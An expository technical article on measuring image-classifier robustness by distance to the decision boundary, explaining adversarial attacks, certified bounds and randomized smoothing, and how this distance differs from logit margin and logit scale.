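# Distance to the Decision Boundary as a Measure of Classifier Robustness, and How It Differs from Logit Scale

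## Classifiers, logits and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "truck". A neural classifier uses a neural network, a chain of simple numerical operations whose adjustable constants (the weights) are learned from labelled examples. Accuracy, the usual score for a classifier, is the share of new test inputs it labels correctly. Robustness is a separate property, which describes how far someone can alter an input before the label changes. One way to measure it is to treat each input as a point in space and take the distance from that point to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches from one class to another.

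Most of the research uses images, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of earlier layers, and the last layer produces one number per class. These final numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, are the logits. They have no unit and no fixed range, and they may be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

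$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is cat. The exponential function is increasing and all classes share one denominator, so the prediction depends only on which logit is largest. Logits of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 also give cat, as do 200, 199 and 198. The last set gives the same probabilities as the first, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

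Temperature is a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before softmax. In the example, $T = 0.5$ raises the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.87, and $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.51, but the prediction stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that dividing the logits by a positive number keeps their order, so predictions and accuracy don't change. They also prove that temperature is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property. As $T$ grows, the class probabilities approach equality, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the top class.

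Temperature scaling became popular because a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own prediction, can differ from its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Fitting a single temperature on held-out labelled data corrected most such mismatches. An engineer can therefore raise or lower a network's confidence after training without changing its predicted class for any input, which is a reason to be wary of judging robustness by the size of the outputs.

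### The decision boundary

With two classes, a network needs only one logit $z$, and the probability of the positive class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $z = 0$, so each class has probability one half. If $z$ is a linear function of the input, $z = w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is a straight line when the input has two dimensions and a hyperplane when it has more. The boundary of a deep network can be curved.

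With more classes, the boundary is the set of inputs where the two *highest* logits tie. Ties further down do not matter; logits of 5, 1 and 1 sit nowhere near a switch. Nor does the boundary have to lie at a probability of one half. Logits of 1, 1 and 0 are on the boundary, and the two leading classes have a probability of 0.42 each. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, write the condition for a class $y$ as

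$$\phi_y(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} z_{y'}(x)$$

The network assigns $x$ to class $y$ exactly when $\phi_y(x)$ is positive, and the boundary of class $y$ is where it equals zero.

Nobody can write down the decision boundary of a practical-sized network in closed form, so researchers look at slices of it. They pick two directions, move away from an image along both, and colour the resulting plane by predicted class. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the boundary is usually very far from the image along two random directions but very close along a few special ones. Any sensible measure of distance to the boundary must therefore use the nearest boundary point in any direction, which random probing will almost never find.

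### How large is a change to an image?

A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers added to the input, one for each input value. Most papers measure its size with the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value.

In a four-pixel grey image with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening every pixel by 0.03 gives a perturbation with ℓ2 norm 0.06 and ℓ∞ norm 0.03. Brightening only one pixel by 0.06 gives 0.06 in both norms. The two perturbations are equally large in ℓ2, but the second is twice as large in ℓ∞.

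The letter ε stands for the largest perturbation that a test allows, and the inputs within ε of an image form its ε-ball. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets every colour value shift by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. This is the customary limit for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 published robust models; for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it is 4/255. Tests of CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm use ε = 0.5.

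These numbers do not convert into one another. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, far above the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 can change a single colour value by half its range, which far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A distance therefore means little without its norm. Input scale also matters, since rescaling pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles every distance.

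### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make a classifier label it wrongly. In an early and often-repeated demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, gave to a photograph. They changed each input value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

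Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial examples using a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ can raise the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when each change is tiny. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and weights averaging 0.01 in size, the logit rises by almost 1. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

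The fast gradient sign method, an attack based on this, takes one step. It computes how the loss (the training penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer) responds to each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is much larger than 8/255, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read the altered images. The confidence figure is more informative than the error rate because it shows that a confident prediction can't be assumed to be safe.

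Later attacks mostly refine the search. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back into the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. An ε-constrained attack looks for the perturbation of at most a preset size that increases the loss the most. A minimal attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the length of that perturbation is the distance to the boundary.

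### Robust accuracy at one ε

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) defines a classifier as ε-robust at an input if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ε-ball around that input. Robust accuracy, the standard score for a fixed perturbation size ε, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to that size. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, also called clean accuracy.

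Researchers cannot test every perturbation, so they run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause errors, so this method can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. To keep results comparable, most groups now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

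### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss. The inner part is an attack that finds a perturbation within the ε-ball that makes the loss high. The outer part trains the network as usual, but on the perturbed images. The two alternate, so each attack is computed against the current weights.

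Goodfellow and colleagues cut their MNIST network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on images perturbed with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later used projected gradient descent to generate the training images, and reported accuracies under attack of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly since then. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images.

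Bunzel finds that the defence lowers clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ setting and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. About half of his comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 loss barely changes.

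### Equal accuracy, unequal distance

Averages like these hide some near-ties, and the near-ties are what make the distance interesting. A version of the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020 lists two CIFAR-10 classifiers with almost the same clean accuracy:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2, ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 94.74% | 80.53% |

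The comparison is not controlled, because the adversarially trained network is much larger and had extra training data. These differences probably explain how it avoided the usual loss of accuracy. Still, someone choosing between the two networks by test accuracy would see a difference of 0.04 points and might well pick the one that fails on every attacked image.

The ordinary network's decision boundary passed within 0.5 of every picture it classified correctly. For the other network, AutoAttack found no boundary that close for about four pictures in five. But robust accuracy at one ε records only whether each picture passes or fails. A score of 0.00% is possible whether typical distances are 0.45 or 0.02, and a picture that passes may be just beyond ε from the boundary or much farther away. The choice of ε is also somewhat arbitrary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue in *MMA Training*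 that it rests on an assumption about which changes people will fail to notice, and that some inputs are inherently more ambiguous than others.

The distance to the decision boundary requires no ε, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list its average over the data as a second definition of robustness, alongside robust accuracy. Two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in how far their inputs lie from the boundary, and the average distance, reported with its spread, is one possible measure of that difference. However, finding the nearest boundary point takes a search for every input, while each prediction already produces logits, so it is tempting to use the logits instead.

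### Two meanings of "margin"

The two quantities are easy to confuse because "margin" is the usual word for both. Ding and colleagues use "margin" alone for the distance from an input to the decision boundary and "logit margin" for the gap between output scores. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise uses "average margin" for the average distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call the distance the "input space margin" and mention "robust radius" and "minimum distortion" as other names for it. Xu and colleagues distinguish the logit margin, which is a difference between network outputs, from the margin, which is a distance in input space. They add that a larger logit margin need not correspond to a larger distance.

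From here on, *boundary distance* means the length, in a stated norm, of the smallest input change that alters the prediction. *Logit margin* means the highest logit minus the second highest. Where the true label is known, many authors instead use the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, which is the $\phi_y$ defined above. The two versions agree on every correctly classified input but differ on misclassified ones. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the true class has logit 1, the first version gives 1 and the second gives −1. Some authors use "decision margin" for boundary distance and others use it for logit margin, so readers have to check which is meant.

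## Defining and estimating the distance to the boundary

Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that a network predicts at input $x$. The boundary distance at $x$, in the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, is

$$d_p(x) = \inf\{\, \|\delta\|_p : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x) \,\}$$

The infimum (inf) is the smallest length, or the limit that the lengths approach if no perturbation attains it. A perturbation that ends exactly on the boundary only produces a tie, so changing the label may take a slightly larger one. As Ngnawé and colleagues note, this distance is also the largest ε for which the classifier is ε-robust at $x$. Robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that lie farther than ε from the boundary. Anyone with the distances for a whole test set can compute robust accuracy at every ε.

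Definitions vary a little between papers. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) counts any change of the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) requires the new label to differ from the true one, so an image the network already misclassifies has distance zero. It also requires the altered image to stay within the valid pixel range.

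For a misclassified input, a large $d_p$ is undesirable because small changes won't correct the error. The signed boundary distance accounts for this. It equals $d_p(x)$ for a correct prediction and, for an error, minus the length of the smallest change that would make the prediction correct. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, built a training penalty on this idea. If the goal is for every example to lie at least $\gamma$ inside its own class, the penalty is $\gamma - d$ for a correctly classified example at distance $d < \gamma$ from the boundary. For a misclassified example at distance $d$, it is $\gamma + d$, because the example must move $d$ to reach the boundary and then $\gamma$ beyond it.

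The signed and unsigned distances have the same magnitude when there are two classes, but their magnitudes can differ when there are more. For example, the nearest boundary to a misclassified picture of a truck may separate cat from dog, and crossing it leaves the picture misclassified.

### The linear case

Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their logits is linear, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $g$ by $w \cdot \delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given length can change $g$:

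$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

Any perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has length at least $|g(x)| / \|w\|_q$. For every norm there is also a direction in which the inequality becomes an equality, so

$$d_p(x) = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the ℓ∞ norm are duals of each other.

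Suppose model A is a classifier with two inputs and logit difference $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. At the point (1, 1) the logit gap is 2, but the distance to the boundary depends on the norm. The weights (3, 4) have ℓ2 norm 5, so the ℓ2 distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.76, 0.68). The weights have ℓ1 norm 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 2/7 ≈ 0.286, reached by lowering both inputs by 0.286. The largest weight is 4, so the ℓ1 distance is 2/4 = 0.5, reached by lowering only $x_2$, by 0.5.

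Limiting the input range can increase the distance to the boundary. At (0, 1), model A has $g = -1$ and an ℓ2 distance of 0.2, with the nearest boundary point at (0.12, 1.16). If both inputs are brightness values that cannot exceed 1, that point is not a valid input. The nearest valid boundary point is then (0.333, 1), at a distance of 0.333.

With more than two classes, the formula gives one distance for each rival of the predicted class $i$, and the boundary distance is the smallest of them:

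$$d_p(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_q}$$

The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest class, so checking only the top two logits can miss it. Suppose the gap in model A is between cat and dog, and add a class "truck" whose logit is $6x_1 + 8x_2 - 11$ below cat's. At (1, 1), truck is 3 below cat and dog is only 2 below. But the gap to truck closes twice as fast, so the ℓ2 distance to the truck boundary is 3/10 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for dog.

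### First-order estimates for deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector. Close to a given input, though, its logits change almost linearly, with the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each input value) in the role of the weights. The hypothesis that a deep network's boundary locally resembles that of a linear classifier goes back to the early literature on adversarial examples, according to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Substituting gradients for weights gives the first-order estimate that Elsayed and colleagues used:

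$$\tilde d_p(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_q}$$

The distance estimate is fast enough to compute at every training step. In their tests, applying a penalty based on it to the network's input and inner layers made training 20% to 60% slower.

How wrong can the estimate be? Consider two inputs and $g(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, whose boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The gradient at a point has twice the length of the point's distance from the origin, which gives these ℓ2 figures:

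| Point | Gap $g$ | Gradient length | First-order estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | infinite | 1 |

The estimate is too short for points outside the circle, where the slope decreases toward the boundary, and too long for points inside, where it increases. At the centre the slope is zero, so the estimate is undefined. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance, and two points with the same estimate can have true distances that differ by a factor of two.

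DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, improves on this by repeating the step until the label changes. Each time, it linearises the network at the current point, computes the distance to the linearised boundary with each rival class, and moves to the nearest one. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. From (2, 0), the steps have lengths 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025, which leaves the point just outside the circle, 0.9997 from where it started. These steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so the algorithm lengthens the total perturbation by 2% at the end.

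From (0.5, 0), however, the first step has length 0.75 and lands at (1.25, 0), outside the circle. The label has changed, so the algorithm stops with a perturbation 50% longer than necessary. Bisecting back along the path would fix this case, but it would not help if the path led to the wrong part of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their greedy search is not guaranteed to find the optimum. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) address this weakness by looking for approximations of the ℓ2 distance with a provable error bound.

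### Exact distances and their cost

Many networks consist of linear layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs) between them. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But if 100 units can switch within the region of interest, there are up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, on-off patterns, and the nearest boundary point could occur under any of them.

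Solvers can rule out most patterns without checking them individually, which makes exact answers possible for small networks. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each rival class, the program finds the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that raises the rival's logit to that of the correct class. The smallest of these perturbations gives the exact distance. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses similar tools to construct adversarial examples and prove that no closer ones exist. It thereby proves that adversarial training increased the distance.

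Troxell and colleagues then tested five leading verifiers (programs that try to prove a network robust within a given ε) on networks and inputs for which the team had already computed the exact distance. Every ε was below that distance, so the right answer was always "robust". With ten minutes per problem, the verifiers each got between 19 and 27 of the 31 problems right. On an older set of 90 problems with fully connected MNIST networks, they each settled between 35 and 47, with six minutes per problem. Each problem is a yes-or-no question about one ε, so finding the distance itself by bisection would require solving a series of them.

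Exact methods are still subject to rounding error. When ε was 0.999 times the true distance, several verifiers reported an adversarial example that did not exist, and numerical tolerances explain many of these errors. The tests also exposed a bug that made one verifier report non-robust networks as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

For the networks that people use on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the practical approach is to find an upper bound on the distance with an attack and a lower bound with a proof. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, uses both bounds to test whether some classes of image lie closer to the boundary than others.

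### Upper bounds from minimum-norm attacks

If a perturbation of length 0.3 changes the label, the boundary distance is at most 0.3. Anyone can check this by running the network once on the altered image. The bound holds however the attacker found the perturbation, so minimum-norm attacks can use any heuristic that works. They differ mainly in how they balance finding a short perturbation against finding one at all.

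The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the two aims into one sum. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\phi_y(x+\delta),\, 0\big)$$

where $\phi_y$ is the logit margin of the true class and $c$ is the price of leaving the label unchanged. If $c$ is too small, the search settles for a short perturbation that fails. If $c$ is too large, it succeeds with a perturbation that is longer than necessary. An outer loop therefore raises and lowers $c$ to find the smallest value that still works, and this makes the attack slow.

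DeepFool's main attraction was speed. On a CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool and an earlier penalty method both produced perturbations averaging about 2.3% to 2.4% of the length of the image vector, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the penalty method took more than 50. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations were five times as long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, because taking equal steps on every pixel suits the ℓ∞ norm and the perturbations were measured in ℓ2. The comparison also used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

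Croce and Hein designed FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, to find shorter perturbations than DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it projects onto a linearised boundary, but it also keeps pixels within their valid range and keeps steering the search towards the original image, even after the label has changed. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* points out that a single run gives robust accuracy at every threshold on perturbation size.

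Other attacks adjust a radius during the search. Scionis and colleagues converted projected gradient descent, which normally works inside a fixed ε-ball, into a minimum-norm attack of this type. The search starts with a radius from the first-order estimate. It shrinks the radius to about the length of the best perturbation so far after a success and expands it after a failure.

All of these searches can end at a nearby boundary point that is not the closest one. To reduce this risk, researchers usually restart from random positions and steer some runs towards particular wrong classes. Combining attacks also helps, because the shortest perturbation that any of them finds for a picture is still a valid upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from a pool of seven attacks, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture, where a query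 is one forward or backward pass through the network. They assigned queries greedily to whichever attack improved the result most per query. Running further attacks never makes a model look more robust, because it can only shorten the estimated distances.

### How far do attacks disagree?

The attack optimality index compares an attack with the best result that a whole pool of attacks achieves. It starts from the robustness curve $\rho(\varepsilon)$, which is robust accuracy plotted against ε. The pool's curve, or frontier, uses the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each picture. If the frontier falls to zero at $\varepsilon_{\min}$, the index for an attack is

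$$\text{AOI} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A^*}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is clean accuracy, $A$ is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and $\varepsilon_{\min}$, and $A^*$ is the area under the frontier over the same interval. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, or 100%.

The area is the mean distance over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero and any distance above $\varepsilon_{\min}$ cut off at that value. Suppose the pool finds distances of 0.2 and 0.4 for two correctly classified images. An attack that finds 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the frontier. With $\varepsilon_{\min} = 0.4$, its index is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. An attack that found 0.3 and 0.6 would also score 50%, because the 0.6 would be cut off at 0.4.

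Scores in practice are much higher than in this example. Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AutoAttack works at one ε at a time, so they ran it at ten values of ε per model and interpolated between the results. The table below gives the mean index over the 13 test models. The AutoAttack column averages the scores that they list for the individual models.

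| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Strong attacks evidently agree well on average, and best in the ℓ∞ norm, where most of the research has been done. But if $A^*$ is a quarter of $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$, a shortfall of one percentage point means that the mean distance is 3% too long, not 1%.

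Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack put robust accuracy at 20.3% for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3.0, while the 12,000-query ensemble reduced it to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated the model's robustness by almost five points. In the ℓ∞ norm at the usual ε, AutoAttack was stronger than the ensemble by 0.2 points on average.

A score near 100% means that an attack found nearly everything the pool found. Every attack can still score well if the whole pool misses the same nearby boundary point. This is a real possibility here because all seven attacks follow gradients, and extreme logits can make a network's gradients unusable.

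To compare distances with logit margins, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distance for each of the 10,000 test images using FAB with no limit on perturbation size. They checked these estimates by comparing the share of test images that were correctly classified and had distances above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε. The mean absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 across the CIFAR-100 models.

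This is reassuring for a single attack, but FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the two figures aren't fully independent. The check also concerns only the number of pictures on either side of 8/255. Confusing a distance of 0.10 with one of 0.20 would not affect the result, because both are above 8/255.

### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

No amount of failed attacking proves that the boundary is far away. That takes a certified radius, a proven lower bound on the distance. (Some authors, including Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use "certified radius" for the true distance and speak of lower bounds on it.)

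The oldest kind of proof uses a speed limit. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance that the input moves. If the logit margin at $x$ is $\phi$ and the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, the input must move at least $\phi / L$ before the margin can reach zero:

$$d_p(x) \ge \frac{\phi(x)}{L}$$

For model A, the constant in the ℓ2 norm is 5, the length of the weight vector, and the bound of 2/5 is exact. If $L$ instead limits the ℓ2 change in the whole logit vector, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{2}\,L$, because one logit can rise while another falls.

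Computing $L$ exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but often one that is much too large. Delattre and colleagues call such products arbitrarily loose. If each of ten layers contributes a factor that is 1.5 times too high, the product is about 58 times too high and the certified radius about 58 times too small.

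Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used a local version of the argument, which needs a bound on how fast the gap can change only near the input. In the circle example, the gap at (2, 0) is 3, and the gradient is never longer than 5 within 0.5 of that point. A move of at most 0.5 can therefore lower the gap by at most 2.5, so the boundary must be more than 0.5 away. A larger neighbourhood can certify a larger distance, but it also includes steeper slopes, which weaken the bound. The best choice certifies 0.58, while the true distance is 1. The bound falls short even when the slopes are known exactly, because it assumes the steepest slope in the neighbourhood applies all the way.

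CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the proof with sampling. It measures the gradient of the gap at many random points around the input, records the largest values, and fits an extreme value distribution to them to estimate the true maximum. The score is the gap divided by this estimate. It takes much less computation than a proven lower bound, but it is only an estimate of one and can be too high or too low. If a steep region is so narrow that no sample lands in it, the estimated maximum is too low and the score too high, so an adversarial perturbation may exist well within the distance given by the score.

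### Lower bounds from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of the network altogether by building a new classifier from it. To classify $x$, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original (base) network on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label. If the base network gives the label A to a share $p_A$ of all noisy copies, the smoothed classifier keeps that label within an ℓ2 radius of

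$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. Delattre and colleagues credit the formula to Cohen and colleagues (2019). With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.32, and a share of 0.99 certifies 0.58.

The formula comes from the case of a straight boundary, such as Model A's. The point (1, 1) lies 0.4 from that boundary, or 1.6 standard deviations when σ = 0.25, so noise leaves its label unchanged with probability Φ(1.6) = 0.945. Applying Φ⁻¹ to this probability gives 1.6, and multiplying by σ recovers the exact distance, 0.4. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, meaning that for any other base classifier with the same $p_A$, the smoothed boundary is at least as far away.

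The formula requires $p_A$ to exceed one half. A version that also uses the runner-up's share $p_B$, $R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, does not require this. With shares of 0.45 and 0.2 and σ = 0.25, it certifies a radius of 0.09, while the simpler formula certifies none.

Because $p_A$ is not known exactly, the certificate uses a cautious lower estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, with a small risk of error. The finite sample limits the radius that can be certified, even when every copy gets the same label. If 1,000 copies all agree and the accepted risk is one in a thousand, the simpler formula certifies a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies in agreement, it certifies 3.81σ, so the number of copies can affect the radius as much as the network does.

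The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. A base network might label everything around a picture as cat, except for a very thin sheet of inputs 0.01 away that it labels as dog. Random noise almost never lands in the sheet, so $p_A$ stays near 1 and the certified radius is large, even though the base network's boundary distance is 0.01. A smoothing radius and an attack distance for the base network therefore describe two different classifiers, and the "lower" bound from smoothing can exceed the "upper" bound from the attack even when both are correct.

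### What a reported distance has to state

Along with a distance, authors should report the norm, the pixel scale, whether the search had to stay within the valid pixel range, and whether the distance is scaled by the image's own norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each ℓ2 distance by the image's ℓ2 norm, so their figures cannot be compared directly with absolute distances.

The estimated distance depends on the estimator and its budget. An attack gives a distance at least as long as the true one, a certified radius is at most the true distance, and a first-order estimate can be too long or too short. The budget for an attack includes the number of steps, restarts and target classes, while for randomized smoothing it includes the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies and the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong.

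The mean distance can change noticeably depending on how misclassified pictures are counted. Suppose that a network gets 90 of 100 pictures right, with a mean distance of 0.5, and that the ten errors each lie 0.2 from the boundary on the wrong side. The mean is 0.50 if the errors are left out, 0.45 if they count as zero and 0.43 if they count as negative. It is 0.47 if each picture's distance is measured to the nearest change of label, whether or not the label is right. Leaving the errors out raises the mean most for less accurate networks.

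Distance estimates also need a rule for handling failed searches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, for some networks, the fast gradient sign method failed on some pictures however large they made ε. Such a failure gives no upper bound on the distance. Leaving these pictures out removes the ones on which the network looked most robust. Entering the largest ε tried treats it as a measured distance, even though the attack did not succeed there. A median avoids the problem if fewer than half of the searches fail and the failures are counted as distances of unknown but large size.

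## Mean logit scale, logit margin and boundary distance

The linear distance formula has the logit gap in its numerator, so a larger gap means a longer distance if the weights stay the same. But the weights almost always differ between two networks, and between two stages of one network's training.

### Measuring the size of the logits

Mean logit scale is the average size of a model's logits over a dataset. It has no standard statistic and can mean the average of the largest logit, the average ℓ2 norm of the logit vector, or the average ℓ2 norm after subtracting the mean logit from every logit. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) relates robustness to logit norms. *Caliber* (2026), a method that adds noise to a model's scores to make the model harder to copy, uses the median logit margin as each model's scale.

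These statistics can rank the same outputs in opposite orders:

| Logits | Largest logit | Norm | Norm after centring | Logit margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 99) | 100 | 140.7 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.12 | 3 | 0.953 |

The first pair of logits is more than thirty times as large as the second by either raw measure, but its margin is only a third as large. Most of its size is an offset that both classes share. Adding 97 to both logits of the second pair, (3, 0), gives (100, 97), which has the same margin and probabilities. A network can produce such an offset by raising every bias in its last layer by the same amount, so a difference in raw logit size may reflect only this offset.

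Centring the logits removes the offset. With two classes, the centred norm equals the logit margin divided by √2, so the two statistics carry the same information. With three or more classes, the centred norm no longer determines the margin. For example, logits of 5, 5 and −10 have a mean of zero and a norm of 12.2, but the margin is zero, so the input lies on the decision boundary.

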